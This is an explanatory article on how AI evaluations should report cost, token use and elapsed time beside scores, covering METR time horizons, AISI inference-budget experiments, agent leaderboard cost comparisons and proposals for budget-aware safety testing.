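# Reporting cost and time in AI evaluations, and combining the results across benchmarks

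## What does an evaluation measure, and what do cost and time add?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system many tasks and applies a scoring rule to each result. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that lets people compare models. Its result is usually published as a single percentage.

That percentage was fairly easy to interpret when language models only answered questions, because each question got one answer. Many current evaluations instead test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, running commands, reading the output and trying again. An agent may finish in two minutes or run for hours, and every step costs money. The evaluator's limits on spending and time therefore become part of the test, but many evaluators still publish only the percentage.

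### From prompt to score

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested models on a set of software tasks. In one of them, a small data-conversion job, the agent receives example files in two formats and has to write a Python script that converts one format into the other. It has to infer the conversion rules from the examples, without being told them. A skilled human needs about 56 minutes for this task.

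A language model on its own can only read and write text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, manages its context (the text it can read at any moment) and determines when a run stops. In the basic harness that METR used for most models, the model writes one command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next. On the conversion task, the model might open the example files, draft a script, run it, hit an error and fix the script. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a word or part of a word, and providers usually charge by the token.

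The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit that the evaluators set in advance. This limit, called the budget, may be set in tokens, dollars or time. Each run, from the start to submission or cut-off, is one attempt. A program then scores the script, and Kwa and colleagues converted each score to a pass or a fail, using the same target that their human testers had worked towards. Because a model acts differently from run to run, they ran about eight attempts per task and averaged the results.

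Vocabulary varies between organisations. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt a "trial" and distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records runs and grades them. The guide also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its agent harness together. Its example of a coding test, in which an agent must fix a login flaw, combines pass-or-fail checks with a log of turns, tool calls, total tokens and the times to the first and last token. Evaluation software can therefore supply much of the data for a report on cost and time.

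Test-time compute, also known as inference compute, is the computation a model uses while it works on a task, rather than during training. An evaluator can increase it by allowing longer reasoning, more commands or more attempts. The harness also affects how much the model uses. For OpenAI's o1 model, Kwa and colleagues used a more elaborate harness than the basic one. At every step, the model wrote a plan, proposed six possible commands (three that followed the plan and three that ignored it) and rated each one twice. The harness then ran the command with the best average rating. For each action, the model therefore produced many times as much text as the chosen command contained.

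### Why "60% correct" is incomplete

Suppose a developer announces that its new model gets 60% correct on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Quite different models could fit that announcement.

The meaning of a 60% score depends partly on how many attempts the developer made at each task. If the developer made one attempt per task, the model succeeds 60% of the time. But the developer may have made three attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them passed, a measure known as pass@3. If all the tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 26% of attempts scores 60% on pass@3, and the developer pays for three attempts at every task. The stricter measure pass^3 counts a task only if all three attempts pass, so under the same assumptions a 60% score requires a success rate of about 84% per attempt.

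Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts help on some more than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of results, covers an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest. Retries help only with the mixed third. If that pattern held over many more runs, the agent would score about two-thirds if any success counted and about one-third if every attempt had to succeed.

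The harness can also change the score. When METR replaced Vivaria, the evaluation software it had built, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under Vivaria, and the other three did not. On a revised set of tasks, the estimates for GPT-4o and o3 barely differed between the two harnesses. The effect was small, but both set-ups came from one organisation that was trying to keep its results comparable. A developer's own harness may differ much more from an outside evaluator's.

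The budget is another factor. The figures below are invented and describe two models on the same benchmark, with the same harness and one attempt per task.

| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 55% |
| $5 | 60% | 60% |
| $25 | 72% | 62% |

Three evaluators can all measure models A and B correctly and report different results because they allow different spending per task. At $1 a task, model B will be well ahead. At $5 the two will tie, and at $25 model A will lead by ten points.

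Each column of the table samples a score curve, s(x), which gives a model's score as a function of the resources it uses. METR lets x stand for money, tokens or time in a note comparing ways to measure agents. The score s can be the quality of the result on one task, the probability of passing it, or the share of a benchmark's tasks that the model passes. A conventional benchmark result is a single point on this curve, at whatever x the evaluator chose. People have score curves too, since most of us do better work in a day than in an hour. Putting a person and a model on the same axes requires a common unit, and dollars are the natural one.

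To measure the curve, an evaluator can either run an agent once with a large budget and check its work at intervals, or start a new run for each budget. The two methods give comparable curves only if the agent works the same way whatever its budget. A person with a week for a job plans it differently from a person with a day. METR suggests that evaluators should ideally tell both humans and agents their budget and scoring rule, but adds that nobody is sure how large the effect is in practice.

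### Cost, elapsed time and human time

The conversion task has three quantities that readers easily confuse: the model's cost, the model's elapsed time and the time a human would need. The cost is what the evaluator pays for the attempt, mostly for tokens. The elapsed time, or wall-clock time, runs from the start of the attempt to its end. The human time is 56 minutes, whichever model attempts the task.

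Kwa and colleagues valued an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, so a human would cost about $134 for the 56-minute conversion task. More than 80% of the successful agent runs in their study cost less than a tenth of what the human would have cost. For the conversion task, a tenth is about $13. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, but it does not publish exact times because they vary greatly with the provider and the set-up.

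Cost and elapsed time can also change independently. Running ten attempts in parallel costs about ten times as much as running one, but may take hardly any longer. If a provider's servers are overloaded, the elapsed time can double without any increase in cost.

Human time depends on which human the evaluator has in mind, though it looks like the most solid of the three. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors make some repairs to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The human times in METR's task set mostly describe skilled people who are new to the job, like the contractors.

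### The time horizon

METR's widely cited summary of agent ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length here means the working time a skilled human needs to complete the task.

To estimate it, METR first needs a length t for every task. For most tasks METR pays professionals to do the work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on which one very slow run has less pull than on the ordinary mean. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. A few machine-learning tasks work the other way round: the length is fixed at eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for about that long. METR then runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve to its passes and failures:

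P(success) = logistic(b × (log2 h − log2 t)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the model's 50% horizon and b is a slope that controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The logarithms are base 2, so the bracket is the number of doublings by which the task is shorter than the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is logistic(0), which is one half. The fit finds the h and b that make the model's observed record most likely. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

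For a model with h = 120 minutes and b = 0.6, an eight-hour task (480 minutes) is two doublings beyond the horizon, so the bracket is −2 and z is −1.2. The predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. It is about 35% for a four-hour task and about 65% for a one-hour task, because each doubling in length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.6), roughly 0.55.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. A probability of 80% means odds of four to one, so z = ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 120 minutes halved 2.31 times is about 24 minutes. This is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, in line with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. METR (2026) writes the equation with natural logarithms in a post on its modelling assumptions, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes β ≈ 0.87. Its general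 formula for the horizon at probability p, h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), gives the same 24 minutes.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works, and the agent may have finished in ten minutes. In a January 2026 note on common misreadings (METR, 2026), a co-author of the original paper describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace at a 50% success rate. Because the labour is serial, a thousand separate one-hour problems, which a thousand people could share out, are still one-hour tasks. The estimates are also least secure for the strongest models. METR marked values above 16 hours as unreliable in May 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) later presented an update that added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon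 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The formula contains the human length of the task, the model's horizon and a slope, but no term for what the model spent. Spending affects the horizon through the token and time limits under which METR collects the passes and failures. The time horizon uses one point from each score curve: the time a person needs to reach the pass mark, and the model's score at a fixed expenditure, which need not equal the human's. So h also depends on x, although the notation leaves x out.

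METR has a reasonable defence for leaving out cost. Kwa and colleagues found that every model in their cost comparison did better with a larger token budget, but they set the limits high enough for success rates to level off, and METR still checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. Once the score has levelled off, spending more would barely change the horizon h, so a claim about what the model can do doesn't need a cost figure. A claim about whether the model is worth using does need one, because two models could share a horizon of 120 minutes while one costs $2 per task and the other $200. If the score is still rising at the token limit, the horizon also depends partly on where that limit was set.

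Two questions follow. First, should evaluators report dollars, tokens, elapsed time or some mixture beside each score? Second, can anyone combine such reports, from benchmarks with different tasks, budgets and harnesses, into a single figure for the length of task, measured by the time a human needs, that a model can do at a stated cost?

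## How much does a score depend on what the model may spend?

On some benchmarks, a model's score levels off by the time it reaches the usual budget, while on others models keep solving more tasks well past it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this difference by giving models far more tokens than usual.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

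McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks, using the same simple harness throughout. Three of the models were successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three were from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The team also reused AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks: a set of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent must break into a system and find a hidden string, and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The combined results cover 12 models, but only two were run on all seven benchmarks.

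Each attempt could use 5 million to 30 million tokens on the five main benchmarks, and 50 million or 100 million on the cyber benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues describe the budgets for the main benchmarks as one to three orders of magnitude above the usual defaults. For the two software benchmarks, that is true only when compared with the lowest budgets used in published work.

Extra tokens don't help a model that runs out of context or stops early, so the harness was designed to address both problems. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older part with the model's own summary. It also let the model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but ended the attempt if another model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent. Each model made five attempts at every cyber task, all with feedback on whether each answer was right. It made ten attempts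 at every other task, five with that feedback and five with only confirmation that the harness had saved the answer.

An attempt counts as solved from the first correct answer onwards, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one, so the score curves can't fall as spending rises. This rule is generous to attempts without feedback. When the team counted only the first or the last answer, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. They dropped most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

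The table compares the typical published budget with the study's limit. Gains are averages over the six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which uses its own point scale. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
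| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench, hard set (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The TerminalBench score rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget rose by little more than a third. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, although this estimate is rough because it is based on such a small increase. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added a third of a point.

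McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of tokens before the limit, the score rose at a rate below one point per tenfold increase in tokens (less than about 0.3 points for the doubling). All six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, all six had flattened within 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at the limit. The SWE-Bench Pro results showed no clear pattern.

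The size of a gain also depends on the token budget it is measured from. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post that accompanies the paper, reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The table shows almost no gain on the same benchmarks because it starts from the largest published budgets. The token figures for those budgets are estimates, since the leaderboards limit time or turns instead. The team worked out how many tokens its own models had used by the point where such a limit would have stopped them.

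The FrontierMath figure also calls for some caution. With only 12 tasks, a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two tasks per model. The newer models' training data may also have included some of the public problems.

A flat curve also doesn't prove that more tokens couldn't help. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsolved attempts ended because the model kept repeating an answer, with tokens left over. A different harness or better information about errors might have put those tokens to use. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points to the first-answer score when models learned that an answer was wrong, and 9 points when they didn't. Feedback also helped significantly on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks. This kind of feedback is realistic for software, because an agent can often run tests, but someone with an unanswered expert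 question rarely has anyone who can check the model's answers.

Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets on most of the benchmarks, and on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench they also gained more from each tenfold increase in budget. Most of the improvement came from solving new tasks and from solving them more consistently. On four of the six benchmarks in this analysis, newer models used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. A small fixed budget therefore tends to understate what the newest models can do more than it does for older ones. These are average trends, and AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

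### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator can use a token budget for one long attempt or divide it among several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using the full budget with ten attempts using a tenth of it each, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded (pass@10).

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten short attempts pull ahead |
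|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M to 10M |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M to 10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M to 30M |

A single answer to a medical or exam question takes few tokens, so making several attempts helps even on a small token budget. In software and mathematics, a short attempt often ends before the model makes progress, so splitting the budget between attempts helps only when the budget is near its maximum. For the newest models, splitting can even lower the score. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

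Pass@10 also assumes that somebody can pick out the right answer, as a test suite can for code but a patient with ten pieces of medical advice can't. The HealthBench figure is also less reliable because another model grades the answers. McFadyen and colleagues checked the grader's marks on answers where two stronger models agreed. With a perfect answer worth 1, the grader marked 17% of them more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low. They argue that the errors cancel out, but pass@10 counts any success out of ten, so it favours answers that are marked too high. An answer 0.2 below the pass mark would pass at least once in ten independent gradings about 84% of the time. Real errors cluster by question, which weakens the effect, but some of HealthBench's 28-point gain probably comes from grading errors. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, since its grader wrongly accepted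 only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

Other experiments also find that the better way to use tokens depends on how many are available. *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a small study of Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks, compared independent samples with an agent that revised its code after feedback. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, independent samples solved 80% of the tasks and the revising agent solved 58%. At 5,000 tokens, the revising agent solved 93% and independent samples solved 78%. In much longer runs, independent sampling can move ahead again. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents on open-ended tasks improved quickly at first but eventually fell below independent sampling, whereas human contestants in past competitions kept improving.

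### The effect on time horizons

AISI estimates 80% time horizons from its capture-the-flag tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 using this method. In February, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

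AISI found that with a cap of 50 million tokens per task, the time horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and one recent model's rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper than under the lower cap. If a horizon doubled every four months under the lower cap, it would double every two and a half months on the steeper trend.

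A cap has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's and plotted the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each one against the time a skilled human would need. The points roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed = c × t^a

Here t is the human time, c is a constant and the exponent a lies between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task twice as long needs twice the tokens if a is 1, and about 62% more tokens if a is 0.7.

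AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million tokens per human hour. If every task needed tokens at this rate, a cap of 2.5 million would stop the agent on any task longer than 100 minutes, however capable it was, but would not affect a half-hour task. A cap of 50 million would raise the cut-off to about 33 hours. A low cap therefore causes failures on long tasks, which determine how far the fitted horizon extends.

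The power law also allows a rough check on how much the cap explains. A budget 20 times as large should multiply the cut-off by 20^(1/a), where a is the exponent. That is a factor of 20 if a is 1 and about 72 if a is 0.7. The measured horizons rose only six- or sevenfold, so the models must have failed many of the longer tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens.

The trend is a loose fit, with variation around it that AISI describes as significant. AISI has tested it only on cyber and software tasks, and can include only tasks that some agent solved. Its round figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than an exponent of 1 would allow, since going from a minute to an hour multiplies the time by 60 but the tokens by about 1,000. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated a steeper relation by a different method. For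 models that answer without written reasoning, it compared horizons measured in human time with horizons measured in reasoning tokens. Ten times the human time went with about 15 times the tokens, an exponent of about 1.2.

The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change, because it exceeds the longest task AISI tested, which takes 12 hours, and only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more. In May AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time within 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of them. A higher cap could therefore add successes for Mythos Preview only on the shorter tasks. AISI also wrote that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon.

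Success rates give more direct evidence. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported an experiment with Irregular, which runs its own cyber evaluations. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Overall, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which is a little over five points per doubling.

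### When a higher bill buys little

The same regularity makes high scores expensive, because each further five points requires doubling the total number of tokens used. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive one. It also plotted the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, this cost first fell as the token budget grew, because very short attempts almost never succeed. It later rose, which AISI attributes to extra tokens being used on attempts that could no longer succeed.

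Spending looks more wasteful when different agents are compared. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000. On Online Mind2Web, which tests work on live websites, running the whole benchmark cost $171 with GPT-5 in a harness called SeeAct and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in another harness, Browser-Use. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the GPT-5 agent scored 42% and the Claude agent 40%. The same overview gives a starker example from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, where one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828 and another scored 57.6% for $1,686.

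Such cases were common on the leaderboard. For each of the nine benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues drew a Pareto frontier, a line through the agents that offer the best accuracy for their cost. The most expensive run was on that line for only one benchmark.

Newer models and longer tasks show a similar gap. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 AI research and engineering tasks, each with a limit of 2 to 12 hours. It scored each result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a deliberately weak starting version and an expert's solution. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at a mean cost of $89.9 per task, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.5. Both costs are estimates from public prices, without the discounts providers give for text they have already processed.

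Those scores are the best of three attempts, but the costs are averages for one. Three attempts would cost about $270 with Opus 4.7 and $50 with GPT-5.5. The average attempt scored 0.739 with Opus and 0.663 with GPT-5.5, so a buyer who can afford only one attempt gets a noticeably higher score from Opus. A buyer who can run GPT-5.5 three times and keep the best result does better than an average Opus attempt, for a little over half the cost of that attempt. The harness may also have lowered GPT-5.5's average. All the models worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and GPT-5.5 gave steadier results in its own harness, with about the same best score.

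### Why both findings hold

AISI gave the same model more tokens in the same harness, which moves it along a single curve of score against spending. The leaderboard and Li and colleagues compared different systems, each at one point on its own curve. Both systems' curves can rise steeply even when the more expensive system scores barely higher than the cheaper one.

In the previous section's invented table, for example, model A scores 60% at $5 a task and 72% at $25, while model B scores 62% at $25. Spending five times as much on model A therefore adds 12 points, but comparing model A at $5 with model B at $25 would suggest that the extra money adds only two.

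Cost differences between systems also reflect token prices. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, against $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5, so a higher bill doesn't necessarily mean that a model used more tokens. On six of the nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. But failure can also raise the cost. An agent stuck in a loop keeps using tokens until something stops it, so a high cost on a leaderboard is sometimes the result of poor performance.

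Separating these causes would require running every model in every harness at several budgets. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), the leaderboard's data have grown to 29,923 attempts with 54 models and 13 harnesses, but many combinations are still missing because agent evaluations are expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 for running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks.

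One leaderboard result that holds the model and harness fixed seems to contradict AISI. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 pairs of runs, and the higher setting brought no improvement in 21. Their abstract describes this as a loss of accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. Most settings were run only once, and 15 improvements out of 36 is close to what chance would produce if the setting made no difference. The increase in reasoning was also small. For Anthropic's models, the high setting allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens, whereas AISI raised the token limit for the whole attempt into the millions. The result is decent evidence that a little more reasoning often doesn't improve accuracy, but it doesn't show what a much longer attempt would achieve.

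Readers can't tell from most published scores whether a model stopped improving or ran out of budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 papers, model announcements and leaderboards that report results on the benchmarks they studied. They found no token limit in 42, no time limit in 47 and no cost limit in 57.

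## Should evaluators report dollars, tokens or elapsed time?

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the machine-learning conference ICML, OpenAI research scientist Noam Brown argues that a single score per benchmark obscures trends in both capability and safety. He proposes that evaluators instead plot a model's performance against the compute it used.

### Brown's proposal

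Brown explained his reasons in a June 2026 interview on the No Priors podcast, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it published the usual grid of one score per model per benchmark. GPT-5.5 was only a few percentage points ahead of GPT-5.4 on some benchmarks, and for the first few hours people doubted that it was much better. Brown says the grid was misleading because GPT-5.4, at its maximum setting, uses much more thinking time than GPT-5.5. He says GPT-5.5 is well ahead when both models have equal thinking time.

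Brown works for the company that sells both models, so outsiders have good reason to want to see the curves behind this claim. But the claim is plausible, because the leaderboard results in the previous section include systems with similar scores and very different costs.

A developer can also raise a score without improving the model. Brown gives the example of running a model five times and having a judge pick the best answer. The reported result looks much better, but the advantage can disappear when every system gets the same compute. He would hold routing layers, which divide work among several models, to the same budget as a single model.

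Brown sees two workable options for evaluators. They can set a budget in tokens, dollars or time, or they can plot the score as a function of compute. People often suggest letting every model think until its score stops rising. Brown says this was practical for GPT-3, which could do little more with $10 million than with $10, but that current models with a reasonable harness can work for weeks on some benchmarks before they level off. According to METR (2026), a score at one fixed level of spending is enough for most purposes if the curve reliably flattens early, but it is less useful when agents are still improving at high levels of spending.

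Brown has the same concern about safety testing. AI developers have policies for testing new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for adding safeguards where necessary. He says most of these policies don't specify how much testers should spend, although a model can do far more with $10,000 than with $10. He acknowledges that some policies handle this better than others, and he takes no position on whether developers should release such models anyway.

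### Prices describe a market as well as a model

A dollar cost depends on the market as well as the model. A provider can change its prices overnight, two providers can charge different amounts for the same model, and a large company may have lower costs than a small one.

Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan, in *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, accept these points but argue that they matter for only one of two uses of an evaluation. The first, which they call model evaluation, helps researchers learn which changes to a model's training or architecture improve it. For this use, they recommend controlling for compute and leaving dollars out. The second, downstream evaluation, helps people who build products decide which system to buy. These buyers care about the price itself, so the evaluation should reflect price cuts.

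They also warn against substitutes for price. Mistral, a French AI company, compared models by the number of parameters (the learned numbers inside a model) active for each token. By that measure, its Mixtral 8x7B looked about as expensive as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but Mixtral cost twice as much on the hosting service Anyscale. If evaluators accept substitutes, every developer can choose one that makes its own model look cheaper.

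Some cost comparisons stay nearly the same when prices change. Kapoor and colleagues tested coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One of their simple baselines reran GPT-4 up to five times, with gradually more randomness, whenever its code failed the example tests. This baseline was about as accurate as the best published agent. Two published agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than the baseline, and a third, LATS, cost over 50 times as much. GPT-4 accounted for nearly all the cost in every case, so a change in its price would barely affect those ratios.

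Price changes distort cost comparisons more when the models come from different providers. To address this, Kapoor and colleagues suggest publishing the numbers of input and output tokens alongside the dollar cost. For example, an attempt that reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $3.50 at the GPT-5 prices in the previous section ($1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens). If the provider later halves both prices, a reader with the token counts can calculate the new cost of $1.75 without running anything again.

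Their distinction is still useful but needs updating. They tested the April 2024 versions of OpenAI's models, before models that reason at length were common, and they didn't consider inference cost the main problem for leaderboards of plain models. Brown's comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 suggests that inference cost now matters for those leaderboards too. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method worked has to control the compute used in testing as well as in training.

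### The expense of measuring a curve

Agent evaluations are already expensive, but measuring a whole curve need not add much more. If an evaluator doubles the budget for each new set of runs, the whole curve costs less than twice as much as its most expensive point, because all the earlier sets together cost less than the last one. For example, budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 add up to 15, and the next budget is 16. Checking a single long run at intervals, instead of doing separate runs, adds little beyond the cost of grading.

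Most of the expense comes from the largest budget and from repeated runs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The leaderboard's team has paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. An evaluator with limited money may have to choose between extending a curve to larger budgets and repeating runs at the budgets already tested. METR's condition helps with that choice. On a benchmark like HealthBench, where AISI found that scores flattened within 16,000 tokens, one budget is enough and the remaining money is better spent on repeated runs.

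To reduce the cost, Brown suggests measuring the curve only up to an affordable budget and projecting the rest from its slope. He points to AISI's results, in which scores climbed steadily up to 100 million tokens without a sudden jump. He also says researchers have done little work on such projections.

Projections of scores at much higher spending could be badly wrong. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* looks at charts with a logarithmic spending axis, where each step to the right multiplies the amount spent. When researchers sample a model many times and count a task as solved if any sample is right, the score often follows a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%. The line has to bend eventually, because no score can pass 100%. Even on the straight stretch, a small error in the slope can make a long projection very inaccurate.

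The model in AISI's example gained about 5.4 points per doubling of its token budget and reached 30% at 50 million tokens. At that slope, it would need roughly 30 billion tokens to reach 80%, about 600 times the largest budget in the example. If the true slope were 4.5 points per doubling, it would need about 110 billion. An evaluator can test the method by predicting the result at the largest budget it has measured from the results at smaller budgets, then publishing the error. This is a fair test of projections one or two doublings ahead, but not of the 30-billion-token estimate, which is nine doublings ahead.

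### Expensive capabilities and safety thresholds

A high cost per success can make a dangerous capability seem more remote than it is. Suppose a model can carry out a serious cyberattack for $50,000 per success. It would look poor on a chart of value for money, but $50,000 is a small sum for a government or a large criminal group, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. Inference also tends to get cheaper. If the price halved every year, the same attack would cost about $6,000 after three years.

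If testers stop each attempt at $100 and don't report that limit, readers will take a failure as evidence that the model lacks the capability. AISI argues that such underestimates matter more as people give agents harder tasks and more autonomy.

Brown's request for a stated budget is therefore most valuable in safety policies. A developer could report that a model failed a given task in 20 attempts, with a budget of $10,000 per attempt. Outsiders could judge that result and, if they had the money, try to repeat it. The budget should depend on what a plausible attacker could spend, which may be far more than an ordinary customer would. Developers will disagree about that amount, but many can currently avoid the disagreement by not stating a budget.

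### Four units compared

Evaluators could also measure energy, the resource closest to the physical work that the computers do. Each unit suits different comparisons.

| Unit | What it helps to compare | What can spoil the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | One model at several budgets or in several harnesses | Models divide text differently, and a token takes more computation in a large model than in a small one |
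| Dollars | Different models, agents that combine several models, and people | Prices change, and they vary with the provider and the customer's discounts |
| Elapsed time | How long users wait, and whether a system can meet a deadline | Server load, hardware and parallel attempts |
| Energy | The physical resources that different systems use | Providers rarely publish it for individual tasks, and it depends on the hardware and on how many requests share a chip |

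Tokens are the best unit for a scientific question about a single model, because the count doesn't change when the provider changes its prices. They work less well for comparing models. A model that uses half as many tokens as another, but four times the computation per token, uses twice the computation in total.

Elapsed time matters even to people with plenty of money. Brown points out that waiting a week for an answer is impractical for most work, and that people have found it more effective to exchange quick replies with a model. People with enough money can run a thousand attempts in parallel, but they can't start a step until the step it depends on has finished. A benchmark for a conversational assistant therefore needs a time limit, whatever its dollar budget.

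Although energy is attractive in principle, outside evaluators usually can't measure it when they use a company's model over the internet. It is also a poor unit for comparing people with machines, because the energy a person uses in an hour has little to do with what that hour of work costs.

Evaluators should record both tokens and elapsed time, which a harness can log automatically. They can then calculate dollars from the tokens and a dated price list, adding any charges for tools or rented hardware. If a report gives only tokens, buyers have to calculate the cost themselves. Dollar figures alone are hard to interpret once prices change, and token counts can't be recovered from them because many combinations of input and output tokens produce the same bill.

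### What evaluators disclosed in 2026

Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) after finding two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. The reports had used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still didn't know which to cite.

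They then scored 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four for simpler question-and-answer or coding tests. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of five kinds of disclosure, including cost. A paper could get full marks on cost by reporting any one of token counts, a dollar cost at a stated rate or elapsed time, but all eight agent papers got 0.

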